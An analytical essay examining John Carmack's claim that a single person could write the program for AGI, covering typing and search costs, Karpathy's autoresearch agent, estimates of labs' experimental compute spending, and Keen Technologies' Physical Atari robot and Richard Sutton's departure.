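Carmack told Dallas Innovates that no one person could rewrite a program the size of Twitter: "You literally cannot type enough in your remaining life." He believes one person could write the program for AGI, because it will be much shorter. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said this might be the highest-leverage moment for an individual in the history of the world.

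This argument accounts only for the work of typing the program. Even a very short program can take a lot of work to figure out and a lot of money to run.

### The cost of typing

At 60 words a minute, or about 300 characters, a typist would need about 67 hours to copy out 30,000 lines. Twitter's 20 million lines would take about 44,000 hours, or 22 years of full-time work. Carmack was 52 at the time and could have finished at 74, so he was exaggerating slightly if he meant typing alone. But programmers spend most of their time thinking, testing and fixing mistakes. If they finish 50 lines a day, 30,000 lines take less than two and a half years and 20 million take 1,600. At that rate, Carmack was right that one person could write a 30,000-line program but not Twitter's code.

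AI has since made typing much less important. IBTimes UK's *AI Superstar Andrej Karpathy Lets Claude Write 45,000 Lines of Code* describes how Karpathy used Anthropic's model Claude to make an interactive map of the United States in the style of the *Civilization* strategy games. He wrote on 26 November 2026 that the map took seven hours and 45,000 lines of code, about the size of Carmack's whole estimate. Nobody has independently verified either number, and Karpathy works for Anthropic. The map leaves out some states and territories.

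If the numbers are right, Claude produced almost two lines a second. At that rate, 20 million lines would take about 130 days. They probably wouldn't make a working Twitter, since the parts of a large program have to fit together, but typing would no longer be the obstacle. Carmack seems to agree that the work has changed. In a 2026 post quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Technology Is War's 'Most Important Advantage'*, he compared hand-coding to martial arts that people once needed for survival and now practise by choice, though he added that "we aren't there yet".

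A short program still has advantages for a lone researcher. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Carmack said programmers often underestimate what happens after the first version, when the code has to adapt to new needs and new people have to learn it. One person can read 30,000 lines in a few weeks and then change any part without consulting a colleague.

Karpathy also knew what he wanted. He could tell Claude to combine 31 public data sources on a grid of hexagons, and he could look at the map to see whether it worked. Nobody can yet describe the missing parts of AGI as clearly.

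### How many short programs are there?

A line of 40 characters, each chosen from the 95 on an ordinary keyboard, can be written in

95^40 ≈ 10^79

different ways, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 30,000 lines, the number of possibilities has more than two million digits. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and no programmer would search through them blindly, as Levin's method does.

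It is more realistic to count ideas. Suppose Carmack is right that AGI needs six more insights and that all six are already in the literature, somewhere among a thousand promising ideas. If each insight improves the system by itself, a researcher can test the ideas one at a time, which takes a thousand experiments. If nothing improves until all six are in place, the researcher may have to try every set of six:

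1,000! / (6! × 994!) ≈ 1.4 × 10^15.

At 350 experiments a day, the first search takes three days and the second takes about 11 billion years. The finished program is equally short in both cases. The difficulty depends on whether a partly correct program performs better than one with none of the right ideas.

Carmack's remarks don't settle whether the insights would show results separately or only together. He told Fridman that they would work "when they're put together in concert" with GPUs and data. But he told Dallas Innovates that he hoped to spend several years building small things that pointed in the right direction, and that plan requires partial progress to be visible. Past research suggests something in between. Researchers knew how to train networks with several layers in the 1980s, but they didn't clearly beat other methods at recognising photographs with these networks until 2012,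 when they combined them with a very large collection of pictures and fast GPUs.

Evolution had the advantage of building on partial progress. An animal that learned slightly better than its relatives could leave slightly more young, so natural selection could build up the human genome through many small changes. The genome would fit on a thumb drive, but it took more than three billion years to evolve from the first living things, and more than 500 million from the first nervous systems. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that simulating the nervous systems of all the animals since then would take about 10^41 operations. That is about five million billion times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4.

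Human researchers should need far fewer trials than evolution did, because they can aim for intelligence, study working brains and read about earlier failures. But evolution's success on Earth may make the search look easier than it was. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone on them to consider the question. Our planet's history would look the same to us even if evolution failed to produce intelligence on nearly every other planet.

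### Letting an AI do the searching

In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, a program of about 630 lines that automates part of this search. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs a short training session, and measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the predictions improve, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries another idea.

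Karpathy reported that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and kept about 20 changes. He said that their benefits added up and carried over to a larger model, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This kind of search is easy because each good idea helps by itself.

Short code made the search easier because the agent could read the whole program before deciding what to change. The agent also started with a working program and could calculate its score within minutes. Some of the insights that Carmack wants may not improve such a score. For example, a better long-term memory might not help a model in its first four minutes of training, even if it were essential after a year, and the agent would then discard it.

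Tools like autoresearch let one person do experiments that would once have needed a team. They don't necessarily help that person compete with a large company, which can run thousands of copies of the same agent.

### What companies spend on experiments

The best evidence of what this kind of search costs comes from Epoch AI's estimate of how OpenAI divided its computing spending in 2024. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, excluding the cost of answering users' requests. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that 9.6 per cent of this, or about $480 million, went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, the generation of artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

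The $5 billion is uncertain because it comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it. The final runs would still be a small share of the total under other assumptions: 12 per cent without the doubling, or 7 per cent if OpenAI was spreading the cost over four years.

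Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts before selling shares. Final runs accounted for roughly 22.6 per cent of $141 million in spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent of $216 million at Z.ai. Final runs may account for a larger share of the calculation than of the spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments.

Some of the other spending went to generating training data, which is more like preparing a curriculum than searching for new ideas, and many experiments only check that a known method will work at a larger size. Still, the figures show that developing a model costs far more than training the finished version, and a programmer who reads the short code afterwards can't see the failed attempts that added to that cost.

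Denain and Wu also point out that a company behind the leaders might avoid much of this expense, because it can learn from publications, rumours and the behaviour of existing models. MiniMax's higher percentage fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, so three companies aren't enough to confirm it. If it is right, one person could much more easily write a program for AGI after someone else had already done so.

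Karpathy wrote microgpt alone, for example, but its basic design comes from a 2017 paper with eight authors, and its optimizer from another paper with two. Both papers built on decades of earlier work. Carmack says the missing insights may already be in print. If they are, it is more likely that one person could put them together, but that person would not have discovered them all.

### What it would cost to test a complete system

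Carmack guessed that a human-level system would need thousands of GPUs and cost perhaps $1,000 an hour. If a system had to learn day and night for three years before anyone could tell whether it had reached the level of a toddler, one attempt would take 26,280 hours and cost about $26 million.

His hourly price may be too low. Epoch AI's calculations for 2024 use a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for each Nvidia H100 chip. At $2 each, 2,000 chips would cost $4,000 an hour, or $105 million over the three years. A failed attempt might show only that one of the six insights was still missing.

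But the cost could be much lower. Carmack told Fridman that the same GPUs might run 128 copies of the system at once, perhaps all learning in parallel. If the copies could pool what they learned, they would collect three years of experience in about 205 hours, at a cost of $205,000 at his original price. Some individuals could afford that. Whether it would work depends on how much of a child's learning has to happen in order, as counting has to come before addition.

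So one attempt could cost anywhere from a few hundred thousand dollars to more than a hundred million, and the length of the code barely affects the cost.

### Why Carmack thinks a lone researcher has a chance

Carmack knows he can't outspend the large companies, and he planned to avoid having to. He told Dallas Innovates that other companies were raising $100 million or $200 million for warehouses full of GPUs, but he wanted to "figure out these six important things" before spending that much of anyone's money.

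His main argument was that the leading companies were all pursuing the same ideas. They hired from the same group of researchers, and when one released an image generator, the others followed within months. He compared himself to a random starting point in machine learning. A training method that starts from only one set of weights may settle on a mediocre solution and miss a better one, and starting again from different weights is an easy way to check. Similarly, a few people who try unfashionable ideas might be more useful than another thousand who try popular ones.

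He had also trained himself to give up bad ideas. Earlier in his career he was crushed when a bright idea failed, but he later made a game of disproving his own ideas as quickly as he could. This matters a great deal for someone with little money, because the cost of a search comes mostly from the ideas that don't work.

The weak point of Carmack's approach is that a small experiment can't show the value of an idea that works only at a large scale. He expects some of the answers to come from work of the 1970s to 1990s that failed because computers were too slow, and some of those ideas could fail again for the same reason. He can reply that a small experiment now involves far more computation. A single modern GPU performs hundreds of millions of times as many operations per second as the one-megahertz computers he mentioned, so he could test many old ideas properly for a few thousand dollars.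 But his approach will still miss any idea that needs ten thousand GPUs.

Carmack's own way of judging forecasts also favours the large companies. He told Fridman he had bet $10,000 against people reaching Mars by 2030, partly because it depended so much on Elon Musk. He had bet another $10,000 on self-driving taxis by the same year, because a dozen credible companies were working on them and betting against them meant "a bet against almost the entire world". By that reasoning, AGI is more likely to come from the many laboratories working on it than from any one person.

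He told Dallas Innovates that the "smart money" was still on a team of researchers, and that the $20 million bet on his own research "might pan out, it probably won't". He had promised his investors only a "non-negligible chance" that he would personally work out some of the important parts. He thought that even a couple of per cent chance justified trying for something worth trillions. A 2 per cent chance of $1 trillion is worth $20 billion on average, a thousand times what the investors put in.

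Carmack's claim is weaker than it sounds. He thinks one person could write the code, and that he has a small chance of being that person.

### Keen Technologies so far

Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, announced its $20 million in funding in August 2022, from investors including Sequoia Capital and the chip designer Jim Keller. That would have paid for about a day and a half of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing of all kinds in 2026. At that rate, $20 million would last three and a half hours.

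Keen was not a one-man project for long. Sutton joined in 2023, and by then Amii was describing a "globally distributed team". *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 paper with five authors, describes the robot that Carmack presented in his 2025 talk. The robot moves an ordinary Atari joystick with three motors while a camera records the screen. The whole system costs under $1,000 to build. In this version the games run on an emulator inside a small computer, not on an original console.

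The game continues while the system decides what to do. About 165 milliseconds pass between a change on the screen and the movement of the joystick, not counting the time the network takes to choose an action. This delay is similar to a person's reaction time. The researchers trained the system from scratch on six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, for five and a half hours at a time. It improved at all six. The runs took nearly 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene.

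They then transferred what the system had learned on one robot to another of the same design. The system did worse at every game. In Pong, it moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. In a further test on two games, performance improved again when the system kept learning on the second robot.

This careful work supports Carmack's view that a useful system has to keep learning after its initial training, but it doesn't provide one of the insights he considers missing. Javed and colleagues set out to build a reliable testing platform, and they used mostly existing methods. The network learns partly by replaying stored experiences, which is a standard technique. The system also still needs a hand-written reward for each game, a requirement of Atari-playing systems that Carmack complained about in 2022. The reward is a score that the screen displays as a pattern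 for the camera to read.

A month later, Sutton and Khurram Javed, the paper's first author, left to start their own company, Oak Lab. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton praised Carmack and said the new company would follow "a slightly different path". He also called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking". Carmack had said in 2023 that the tools of deep learning would almost certainly lead to AGI. A statement by Sutton, which Cole (2026) quotes in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, makes clear that the two men agree on the importance of learning from experience. However, they seem to disagree about how much is still missing.

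Oak Lab wants its systems to learn without storing or replaying data. Its long-term goal is a system with a trillion weights that can learn and plan on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. The electricity would cost less than a cent an hour. If Oak Lab succeeded, anyone could afford to run an AGI. Cole describes the company as in its earliest stages.

Four years of Keen's work have produced a good experimental platform and no public sign of the toddler-level AI that Carmack hoped for. It is too early to call the project a failure, because his date is still more than three years away and a private company doesn't have to publish what it finds.

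Even a failure would be only weak evidence against Carmack's larger claim. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that one person could write the program for AGI and, if so, a 5 per cent chance that Keen will do it by 2030. If Keen fails, the first estimate should fall only to about 49 per cent. Success would be much stronger evidence, especially if Carmack published the code and other people could run it. But if Sutton, Javed and the rest of Keen's team helped build the system, it would support his estimate of the program's length more than his belief that one person could write it.
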